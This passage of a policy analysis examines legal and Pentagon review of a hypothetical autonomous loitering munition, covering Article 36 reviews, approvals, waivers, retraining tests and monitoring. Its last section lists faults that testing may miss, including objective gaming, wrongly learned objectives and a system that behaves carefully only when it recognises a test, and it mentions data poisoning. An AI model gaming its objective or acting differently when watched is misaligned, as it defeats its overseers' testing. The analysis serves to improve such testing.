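The munition does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so engineers can't test it for proportionality. The commander has to make that judgment before launch, for every place in the box where the munition might find a tank. The monitor can help by enforcing no-attack zones around known buildings.

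Suppose the warhead endangers people within 50 meters. Adding the 195-meter margin that the monitor needs for position error and delay gives each zone a radius of 245 meters and an area of about 0.19 square kilometers. Ten isolated farmhouses would close off about 7.5 percent of the 25-square-kilometer box, which a commander might accept, but a hundred could close off up to 75 percent.

**Precautions.** The Protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The results for R3 and R4 are direct evidence of whether an operator could do so. The lawyer should ask for the operators' record of handling both the munition's own mistakes and staged ones.

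The law requires only what is feasible, so a design choice can change what it requires. If a munition keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio link, the operator can't feasibly cancel the attack. Accepting this without question would let the designers remove a safeguard and then excuse its absence, so it is better for the lawyer to ask whether the munition could feasibly have broken off the attack by itself, and to require that setting near civilians.

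### An approval with conditions

Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan gives the example of a self-driving vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle can tell combatants from civilians at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but is far less accurate at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. In Australia, reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" and list considerations for its use.

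For the example munition, the conditions might be:

- Use it only where the commander expects fewer than 50 civilian vehicles during the search.
- Do not launch it into smoke.
- Load no-attack zones for all known inhabited buildings.
- Set it to break off if it loses the radio link.
- Use only the software version that the reviewers examined.

A commander can check the software version and the radio setting before launch. The number of civilian vehicles is a forecast, and smoke can appear after launch, so the reliability of these two conditions depends on the commander's information. The trials that compare commanders' forecasts with what enters the box would show whether a lawyer can rely on the forecasts.

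A legal review would not necessarily cover "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider human control and judgment an implicit requirement of the law of war, while the United States calls them useful guidance for complying with it. An American reviewer would therefore apply the phrase as policy, not law, and a weapon could fail to meet the directive without being unlawful.

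### Why learned components are hard to review

Buchan identifies four difficulties with AI. Developers can't always explain why a learned system acts as it does. Its training data may be incomplete or biased. It may keep learning after the review and develop new behavior. An enemy may also tamper with it or disguise a protected object as a target, for example by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

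Buchan says the technical experts have to satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to limit the system to defense or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the state can't field the weapon.

The demand for an explanation is the most debatable part. Buchan's warning that without one, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement" is too strong if the record is long and the tests match the conditions of use, since a large sample rules out luck. An explanation matters more when the army wants to use the system somewhere new. Shaya's network, for instance, could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, so its high score was little evidence of how it would perform on other terrain. A lawyer who gets good statistics without an explanation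 could therefore approve the munition for the tested conditions but refuse to extend the approval to other conditions by analogy.

The example munition's recognizer doesn't learn during use, so reviewers know which version they are approving. If it did, the approval could soon be out of date. The ASPI Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law* makes this point and concludes that reviews are necessary but not sufficient for weapons that learn during use.

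### Proposals for adapting the review

**Lawyers in the design team.** Sanders and Copeland (2020) argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the traditional method of legal review isn't enough and that reviewers need to take a greater part in the study and development of a weapon. If a lawyer had helped draft R2, the program office might have included armored ambulances from the start. Adding them after the live trials could mean collecting new images, retraining the recognizer and repeating the tests.

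Early involvement could also make lawyers less independent. A lawyer who has spent three years advising on the munition's design may be reluctant to reject it. The state could have one lawyer advise the designers and another make the final decision.

**Tests based on legal questions.** Copeland recommends testing the software in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. Lopez Conte (2026) catalogs such scenarios for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

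For the example munition, testers could write sets of scenes that differ in only one legally important fact. A tank might stand in an open field, beside a clinic or under a white flag. If the munition attacks in all three scenes, the lawyer knows that a person has to make the distinctions the software misses. An overall error rate would not reveal this, because the munition correctly identified a tank each time.

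Testers can use simulation to estimate how often a non-deterministic system makes mistakes, provided they have validated the simulation with live trials in matching conditions. *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warns more broadly that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, but that warning is reasonable only for rare cases and new surroundings.

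The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS), calls for a new review when a change has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wants to delete "significant" because it says the word gives states too much room to avoid a review.

Buchan also limits the duty to material changes and rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously. Software that passively defends a network needs a new review if it gains the ability to attack enemy networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

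It is harder to decide whether retraining the munition's recognizer requires a legal review, because the specifications don't change but the new version may attack different vehicles. Nobody can tell whether the impact is significant until testers have measured it, so the tests have to come before that decision. Testers could run each version on the same scenes, including scenes with buses and ambulances, and send the lawyer every result that has become worse as well as the overall score.

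### British and Australian practice

Britain and Australia are parties to the Protocol. In a 2016 account of its weapon reviews, which Buchan quotes, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review, which is a lower threshold than a "significant" change. The ministry also conducts its own review of equipment that another country's forces already use.

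Britain also considers possible changes in the law. Buchan suggests that states do this to save money, since a new treaty could ban a weapon soon after they have paid for it. A British reviewer might therefore consider the possible results of the UN talks, although Article 36 requires only a check against existing law.

Australia has published more about how it reviews autonomous weapons in particular. Its revised 2024 guide adds Copeland's functional review to the traditional steps and extends reviews over a weapon's whole life. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide whether the finished weapon is lawful, and later monitor it in service. The defense force planned to test the functional review for 12 to 24 months from March 2024.

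The two approaches would treat monthly retraining somewhat differently. Under the British rule, someone has to decide whether the new version changes the munition's "use or capability", and the program office might say it doesn't, because the munition still does the same job. An Australian lawyer who is already monitoring the munition doesn't have to wait for anyone to report a change. But continuous monitoring requires lawyers with access to test data for every weapon in service, which would be expensive for a large military.

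### Software that only recommends targets

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether the term includes software that proposes targets for people to approve. Buchan argues that it does if the software directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan's examples are three Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Officers make the final decisions, but the software informs their choice of targets. Under this test, software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not need a review.

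Where's Daddy? is the best argument for reviewing the software as well as the weapon. It is designed to help forces strike people at home, where families and neighbors are likely to be. A lawyer who reviewed only the bomb would find an ordinary, lawful weapon and never examine that risk. A lawyer who also reviewed the software could require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike and ask commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are present.

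The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. An Army regulation from 1979 limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and the components that directly injure people or damage property. This narrow rule is practical because modern armies use many sensors, databases and planning tools, and reviewing them all could take lawyers away from reviewing weapons. Also, a program that only makes recommendations can't break the targeting rules by itself, because a person can reject them.

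The Geneva expert group may have widened the duty to review weapons without settling what it covers. Its report of September 4, 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The new wording could cover a sensor that might only potentially send data to an autonomous weapon, which would make the sensor subject to review under Article 36. In a network, the combination may also change from one attack to the next, so a lawyer could not know in advance which combination to review.

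Buchan's line between targeting and support seems more workable. It excludes weather stations and navigation but includes the programs whose mistakes can lead most directly to a wrongful attack. The argument that a person can refuse the software's advice is weak when that person has two minutes to decide and no other source of information. Reviewers could also set conditions for targeting software, such as a maximum age for the data behind each proposed target.

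### Weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where, and that AI makes the problem much worse.

Existing law requires attackers to direct an attack at a specific military target and limit its effects, which they can't do if they don't know what the weapon will do. The expert group's draft would prohibit using a weapon when users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats that clause, along with requirements for predictability and reliability, as a way to apply the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons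 and attacks.

The opposing view is that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it has no lawful use. Article 36 supports this, since it requires states to identify the circumstances in which a weapon would be unlawful. A munition with an unknown error rate could be safe for civilians in a stretch of ocean where every ship is an enemy warship. Banning it there would protect no civilians and might lead a navy to use a larger and more destructive weapon.

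Much depends on whether "unpredictable" means that nobody can foresee a single outcome or that nobody knows the error rate. An artillery crew can't foresee where each shell will land, but it knows from trials how widely shells scatter, so it can keep the impact area away from civilians. The example munition is similar in clear air. Nobody knows which vehicle it will attack, but testers know what area it stays within and roughly how often it makes mistakes. Testers have no data for snow, so in those conditions the commander doesn't even know the error rate.

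Confining a weapon can make up for that ignorance only if the weapon reliably stays inside its limits, as R1 requires, and the commander knows that no civilians will be there. Both conditions may hold at sea or in a closed desert area, but neither is safe to assume for a box with roads running through it, especially if the enemy can jam or falsify the munition's navigation signals. In such places the ICRC has the better argument, because a lawyer can't set meaningful limits on an error rate that nobody has measured.

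The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and then lose that status before the weapon arrives, but a tank rarely becomes a civilian object. The example munition would meet this restriction because it is designed to attack only armored vehicles, though it could still hit something else by mistake. The expert group included the restriction in earlier drafts but later removed it.

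### Whether national reviews can replace a treaty

States that oppose new rules argue that existing law and national reviews are enough. Russia told a September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Legal scholar Valentin Jeutner also argues that comprehensive law already applies to autonomous weapons (Legal Theory Blog, *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

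The best case for national reviews is that only the state developing a weapon has the software, the test results and the plan for using it. A treaty can prohibit attacks with unforeseeable effects, but reviewers need that evidence to determine whether a particular recognizer works in smoke. Some states would refuse to share it. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, stated for the record at a September 4 United Nations meeting that the expert group's report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. It also said that the report's passage on legal reviews creates no new duty for states outside the Protocol.

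Critics reply that legal reviews can't protect people everywhere when few states visibly carry them out. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell a rigorous review from a formality. Two countries could examine the same evidence on the example munition, and one could approve it for the busy box while the other refused, without either having to explain its decision. At the September meeting, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but says the law "does not provide all the answers".

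Supporters of a treaty had hoped for a decision in November 2026. About 100 countries backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

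Even if a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, each country's lawyers would still have to review new weapons, using test evidence, to check whether the ban covered them. But national reviews can't set a common minimum, because each state decides what the law permits. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about where to draw the limits, though the treaty's opponents have the stronger one about who can check a particular weapon. Supporters of a treaty also have reason for caution, because Article 36 is already binding and many of its parties appear to ignore it.

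Some proposals would improve the reviews without waiting for a treaty. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. The ICRC asks states to share how they conduct reviews, though not necessarily the results. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) goes further and suggests publishing certain results, involving independent bodies in enforcement and requiring further review when new evidence of harm appears. If a state published its method, other states could check, without seeing the answers, whether its lawyers had asked about ambulances, smoke and surrender.

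## Approval, waivers, retraining and monitoring

Under the January 2023 directive, the example munition must pass the senior review by top defense officials before formal development and again before fielding, even if its legal review is favorable.

### Who signs, and what they verify

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the development approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs the fielding approval. Each approval requires all three signatures, so any signer can block it.

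In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive does not cover earlier science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Engineers could therefore build and fly a prototype of the munition before any senior official reviewed it. They could not use the prototype in combat without that review, even as an experiment, because the Department of Defense counts any operational use as fielding.

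The officials have to verify different things at each approval:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design "incorporates the necessary capabilities" to allow it | Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it |
| Time and area of engagements | The system is designed to keep to what people intended, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
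| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for this risk | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance and reliability in realistic conditions |
| Reprogramming | No separate item | Tests have demonstrated that it is fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

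Before development, officials have only drawings, calculations and simulator trials to assess whether a design allows appropriate human judgment, but these can still reveal a bad design. If the munition shows the operator its target 2 seconds before a 10-second dive, simulator data on decision times would show about 17 percent of abort orders coming too late. Officials could then send the design back before anyone built it.

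A calculation is no longer enough for the fielding approval. The program office needs abort times measured on the real radio link, and R4 results from typical operators who took the course the army will teach. But the Department of Defense doesn't specify how much evidence makes something "demonstrated". One smooth exercise in front of visiting officials might qualify, although a trial with 29 staged errors would be far better evidence.

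The two rows with no separate item before fielding are also a weakness. R1 and R2 provide the evidence on area and on risk to non-targets, but the fielding approval covers them only through tests that "assess" performance, and a test can do that even if the munition performs poorly. The directive's general demand for sufficient confidence still applies, but officials would do well to ask for the R1 and R2 results by name.

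### Waivers for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who sign approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in a case of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver removes the requirement for the two approvals and their checklists. The core sentence on human judgment, the testing rules and the military services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the example munition, the army would still have to test it, but would lose the outside check on whether those tests were good enough.

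*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing each waiver. The notice must give the waiver's rationale and expected duration and describe the weapon. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress already required on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

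Thirty days is long enough for an army to use the munition in battle before Congress hears about it. The rule also doesn't cover cases where a program office skips the review without a waiver because it concludes that its weapon is semi-autonomous, or that an earlier approval covers a new version. The duty to notify applies to any successor to the directive, but if a successor dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

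### When a changed weapon needs a new review

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs "substantially" from the approved one in any of five respects and so falls outside the scope of the original approval. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's recognizer on a month of new imagery from the front, where snow has fallen and the enemy has started covering vehicles with a new kind of netting.

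| Respect | A change that would probably count | The retrained munition |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Software that also chooses the search area | Same design, new internal settings |
| Missions | Attacking vehicles that another drone reports | Unchanged |
| Operating environments | Cities, after approval for open country | Snow |
| Targets | Trucks as well as armored vehicles | Unchanged |
| Expected countermeasures | Inflatable decoys, after approval against camouflage only | New netting |

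The retrained munition arguably differs in three of the five. The munition is retrained to keep up with the enemy's camouflage, which would be impossible if it needed two senior approvals a month. But if no retraining ever counted as a substantial change, the approval would soon cover software that no official had considered.

The directive doesn't name anyone to decide what is substantial. The military services have to submit weapons that need approval, so in practice the service that owns the munition decides first, and it would rather avoid two more reviews. The working group can advise the service, but only on request.

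Whether the original approval covers the snow therefore depends on how officials word it. "Armored vehicles in all weather" would cover it, but "armored vehicles in conditions the program has tested" would not. Officials could also write the limits in numbers. They might approve future versions in advance if each meets R2 separately in every listed condition, and require a new review for any other condition.

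They should also require testers to compare each version with the one that officials approved, not just with the previous month's. If the rate of wrongful attacks rose by 10 percent a month, no single update would look substantial, but the rate would triple in a year.

A weapon's use can also change while its design stays the same. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to destroy static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. An aircrew can judge whether such an improvisation is working, but if a commander improvises with an autonomous munition, its target recognizer may have to identify vehicles from an angle or in a setting that nobody tested.

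### Operating states and the state transition matrix

The Department of Defense also has rules for retesting a weapon after its software changes. They rest on two ideas from conventional engineering. An operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that describes the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states the system can move between. For the example munition, a simple matrix might look like this:

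| From | To search | To dive | To circle | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Dive** | No | – | Yes | No |
| **Circle** | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| **Disarmed** | No | No | No | – |

After a software change, testers look for new states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new or revised state, and a change in the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. For example, if engineers let the munition go directly from circling to diving so that it can attack sooner, the matrix entry for that transition changes from "No" to "Yes", and testers can see at once that the munition has a new way to start an attack.

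Retraining the recognizer changes none of these entries. The matrix shows that the munition can go from searching to diving, but not which vehicles trigger the dive, so a version that dives only at tanks has the same matrix as one that dives at school buses.

Engineers can't extend the matrix to cover what happens inside the network, because there would be too many states for anyone to fill in. Even 50 internal values that are each on or off can combine in about a million billion ways, and a real network has far more values. Every retraining would also change the matrix. It is still worth keeping for the munition's modes and its monitor, but testers need to compare behavior when they test the recognizer.

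### Retesting the munition after a month of new imagery

The program office doesn't have to repeat every test, because retraining affects the four requirements differently.

| Requirement | What retraining could change | What testers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| R1, place and time | Nothing, if the monitor is isolated and its code is identical | A check of the monitor's code and a short run on the flight computer |
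| R2, wrongful attacks | Which vehicles the munition attacks | Held-out images, simulation and live encounters |
| R3, abort orders | Nothing in the radio link | A few timed aborts |
| R4, operators | Which mistakes operators face, and how early a target appears on the screen | Trials that use the new version's own mistakes |

R2 takes by far the most flying time to test. Its 2,995 encounters without a failure take about 50 hours, so repeating the test after monthly retraining would take 600 hours a year. Good software would also often fail. A munition ten times as safe as R2 requires has a 74 percent chance of passing each month, but only about a 3 percent chance of passing 12 months in a row. A longer test that allows one failure in 4,740 encounters raises that chance to about 36 percent.

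Testers can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same scenes and studying the cases where they disagree. The Department of Defense calls this differential testing in its 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems. Suppose the approved version wrongly attacks 60 vehicles in 100,000 simulated encounters. The new version wrongly attacks 30 of the same vehicles and 12 that the old one spared. Its total is 42, so the overall score has improved despite the 12 new errors.

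The 12 new mistakes matter more than the score. If 10 of them involve buses in snow, and only 1,000 of the encounters were in snow, the new version's error rate in snow is at least 1 percent, ten times R2's limit. This could easily happen if the month's imagery showed many tanks in snow but few buses. The army should then either not use the new version in snow or have engineers add pictures of buses in snow to the training data and retrain it.

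If the comparison shows no new kind of mistake, testers have some reason to give weight to earlier trials. Counting those trials as 2,000 clean encounters would leave 995 to fly, which would take about 17 hours. Testers would still need live flights in snow if they had validated the simulation only in summer.

### What fast reprogramming costs

The directive sensibly requires fast reprogramming. If the munition starts attacking snowplows, the army needs a corrected version within days and can't wait for the next yearly upgrade.

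A demonstration of speed can be misleading, though, if it leaves out testing. Suppose engineers retrain the recognizer in 2 days and testers need another 3 weeks. The army waits 23 days for a tested version and has to ground the munition or restrict its use in the meantime. The program office should time the whole process, from discovering the fault to loading the tested software.

Fast retraining also produces more versions to test. If engineers train separate recognizers for snow, desert and woodland every month, testers face 36 new versions a year. The Department of Defense warns in the manual that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so engineers can't assume the second model will behave like the first. It requires test plans to state how often engineers retrain, and to track versions of the data and the model.

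The new imagery also carries a risk, because the enemy partly controls the battlefield it comes from. An enemy who knew that the army retrained the system monthly could stage misleading scenes for the army's cameras. The manual calls such deliberate manipulation "data poisoning" and requires testers to include it in their trials.

### Monitoring after fielding

The fielding approval requires monitoring that detects changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and its use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for collecting data, and the military service that owns the weapon arranges the monitoring. The 2024 manual also requires programs to decide in advance which events will trigger new operational tests. Testers have to support timely detection of data drift and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

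Counting mistakes is a slow way to find a problem. In the earlier example, the munition errs in 2 percent of encounters in smoke and 0.05 percent in clear air. Suppose it makes ten searches with 20 non-targets each, or 200 encounters, on a battlefield where 30 percent of encounters are in smoke. It would make about one wrongful attack, and quite possibly none. But about 60 of the encounters would be in smoke, when testers had assumed 2. The army could therefore detect the danger on the first day by measuring smoke, without knowing whether the munition had hit the right vehicles.

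Learning what the munition hit is harder. It destroys itself on impact, so it has to transmit its video beforehand, and jamming may prevent that. Even with the video, someone has to establish whether the vehicle it hit was a tank. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that testing after acceptance takes continuing staff and money, can disrupt operations and raises concerns about data security.

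The incident repository proposed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill could also help, especially by recording near misses, which can outnumber wrongful strikes. If operators stop 90 percent of the munition's wrongful attacks, the army gets nine warnings for every wrongful strike. The records could also show how well operators perform in combat. If they stop only 60 percent of wrongful attacks there, the repository would show six near misses for every four wrongful strikes, evidence that the R4 trials were too easy.

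That works only if people notice and report the strikes. If the army never learns that two of the four vehicles were civilian, operators will appear to have stopped 6 of 8, a better rate than the real one. The repository would also need the number of encounters, since ten incidents in 1,000 encounters and ten in a million call for different responses. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not remove it just by rewriting its own policy.

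### What is known of the process in practice

Almost nothing is public about how the senior review has worked. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. After the 2023 revision, a senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that the details were classified. Because officials won't discuss particular weapons, outsiders can't tell how many have passed, failed or received a waiver.

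In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees much of the evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, reports that the office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Its land warfare section, which would probably oversee an army munition, went from 19 positions to 5. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The White House's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

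A program that leaves the list still has to follow the directive's testing rules, but the office no longer approves its test plans, so the service that wants the weapon has more say over whether the tests are adequate. The effects may already be visible. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a GAO finding that, because of the staff cuts, weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

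Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office also removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that informing the public about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions.

Hegseth has also concentrated authority over drones. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June 29 memo from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), puts one manager in charge of most uncrewed and autonomous systems outside the current major programs. The manager decides when programs move to the next stage, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and judges when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding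 of any system, as far as the law allows.

Putting these powers in one office makes it clear who is responsible for a bad weapon. It also gives the person who must field drones quickly a large role in judging whether they are safe. The memo doesn't mention the autonomy directive, so the senior review still applies, but the reviewers are fairly close to the program. The deputy secretary, who grants waivers, is the manager's boss and chairs the board that guides the manager's work. The board's initial list of members includes all the officials who sign approvals except the under secretary for policy, or three of the four. Hegseth exempted the manager's staff from hiring freezes and layoffs, a protection that the testers did not have.

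The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could complicate the process further. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, and that the project's leaders planned to discuss with Congress, by the end of 2026, powers to buy weapons. The directive's list of organizations that must submit weapons for review does not include a new combatant command. The command's weapons would still need approval, but the next version of the directive should say who must request it.

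### The case for speed and the critics' reply

In the June memo, Hegseth argued that adversaries together build millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he similarly concluded that the test office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops and performed redundant functions that the law did not require.

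If testers hold back a version of the example munition trained on the enemy's new netting, the army has to keep using one that misses more tanks, and soldiers may die because of the delay. Some approvals also protect fewer civilians than others. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons fire only at equipment, and some would be exempt from the senior review anyway.

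Critics reply that fast fielding means finding faults on the battlefield instead of the test range. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight points out in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that Congress created the test office in 1983 after embarrassing weapons failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat. In a June 2026 letter from his office, Senator Ruben Gallego argues that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

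Both sides have a point about retraining, because slow tests and missing tests are both dangerous. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* accepts that the military can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it, and proposes more automated testing together with independent oversight. For the munition, that would mean keeping a large set of validated scenes ready, so that testers could compare a new version with the approved one overnight. Building and updating that set takes skilled testers, so deciding in advance which changes need a new review is a better way to gain speed than employing fewer of them. If troops need the munition before that work is finished, the deputy secretary can already grant a waiver, which at least records a named official's decision.

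## Whether these procedures would reveal misaligned or unpredictable behavior

A large set of validated scenes would let testers check each new version of the example munition overnight, but only for faults that appear in those scenes. A recognizer that mistakes one truck in 50 for a tank will do so on almost any test range, but a system that competently pursues the wrong objective may behave perfectly until it meets a situation the testers left out.

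The table sorts faults by what a test would have to do to find them.

| Fault | Example | Procedure that could catch it | How it could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | The munition attacks 1 truck in 50 | Held-out images and the R2 trials | Testers reuse a few vehicles that it happens to recognize |
| Errors in rare conditions | It makes most of its mistakes in smoke | Designed experiments and boundary testing | Nobody thinks to vary that condition |
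| Unforeseen interaction between systems | Two munitions confirm each other's mistake | Trials of whole units, partly simulated | The combination first occurs in combat |
| Exploiting a gap in the stated objective | It hunts wrecks because they count as hits | Comparing the training score with the mission's results | Testers use the same faulty score |
| An objective learned wrongly that matches the right one in tests | It attacks anything that leaves track marks | Scenes that separate the cue from the target; a search of the training data | Testers never suspect that cue |
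| Behavior that changes when the system recognizes a test | A planning program is careful only in exercises | Records of real use; examination of the system's internals | Every trial looks like a trial |

The procedures described so far mainly target frequent errors, rare conditions and bad interactions. Other faults are harder to detect because the system may still score well on the measure used to train it.

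### What the directive asks testers to look for

In its January 2023 directive, the Department of Defense asks testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" but doesn't define the term. Nobody can write a pass mark for behavior they didn't anticipate, so the clause can only require a process. It could mean that testers must explain any unexpected behavior that appears in a trial, or that they must also search for it. The second reading makes more sense, because under the first a program could comply by running so few trials that no unexpected behavior appeared.

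Emergent behavior can come from parts that each work as designed. Suppose the munition attacks when its score for a vehicle exceeds 0.9. To reduce missed tanks, engineers let each munition add 0.1 to its score whenever a neighbor reports the same vehicle at 0.7 or more. Two munitions each score a tractor at 0.75. After one exchange of reports, both scores rise to 0.85, and after a second they reach 0.95 and both munitions attack. Neither would have attacked alone, so testing one munition at a time could not reveal the fault.

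Testers can fly two munitions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An army with ten kinds of autonomous system has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that subsystems that perform well separately can fail when combined. It recommends methods including mixed live and simulated trials and system-theoretic process analysis, in which a team maps which parts control which others and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situations. That analysis can find the feedback loop without a flight test, but only if the team knows that the munitions exchange scores.

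A civilian accident shows how such a fault can get past testers. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes how a self-driving car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian during an unnecessary maneuver. The analysis it cites attributes the accident to several layers of failure. The car relied on neural networks that could not predict what might happen after a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle at the intersection, and Cruise had not tested all the safety-critical situations. Cruise essentially shut down its operations afterward.

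The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Its open-ended list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and other enemy action. A wrongly learned objective is not listed, but the definition still covers it, because a munition that seeks the wrong targets is not performing as intended. The omission could still matter because test teams tend to plan around named causes. A program office could test for jamming, decoys and coding errors without checking what its recognizer has learned to look for.

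### Black boxes and systems that keep learning

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that learned components can be black boxes, meaning that testers can observe their outputs but not the reasons for them. This is because the patterns these components use depend on their training data as well as their code. The Department recommends supplementing statistical trials with adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers, recordings of the component's internal states, and a runtime monitor.

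Average results can be a poor guide to the worst case. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, a standard designed experiment depends on a system behaving between the tested conditions much as it does at them. The behavior of learned components doesn't always change that smoothly, so these designs tend to make a system look more predictable than it is. The 16-combination experiment described earlier has this weakness. The guidebook therefore calls for a separate search for worst cases, in which the result of each test determines the next. The automated tools for this search need an accredited simulation, and they miss any failure that the simulation doesn't reproduce. Formal methods can also sometimes establish an upper bound on a trained model's error.

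Components that keep learning after fielding are even harder to test. The autonomy guidebook calls this dynamic learning and says that test results give only a "snapshot" of such a system. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a plowed field. A system can also lose what it learned at the start, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If the example munition updated itself after every flight and encountered no ambulances for 100 flights, it might stop telling them apart from armored vehicles.

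The guidebook doesn't tell programs to avoid dynamic learning. It points out that an enemy may exploit a system that always responds the same way, and that outdated test procedures could delay a useful capability. It recommends continuous testing, with monitors and recordings. For a weapon, it is safer to freeze each version before testing it, as with the example munition's recognizer.

### The odds of seeing a rare fault

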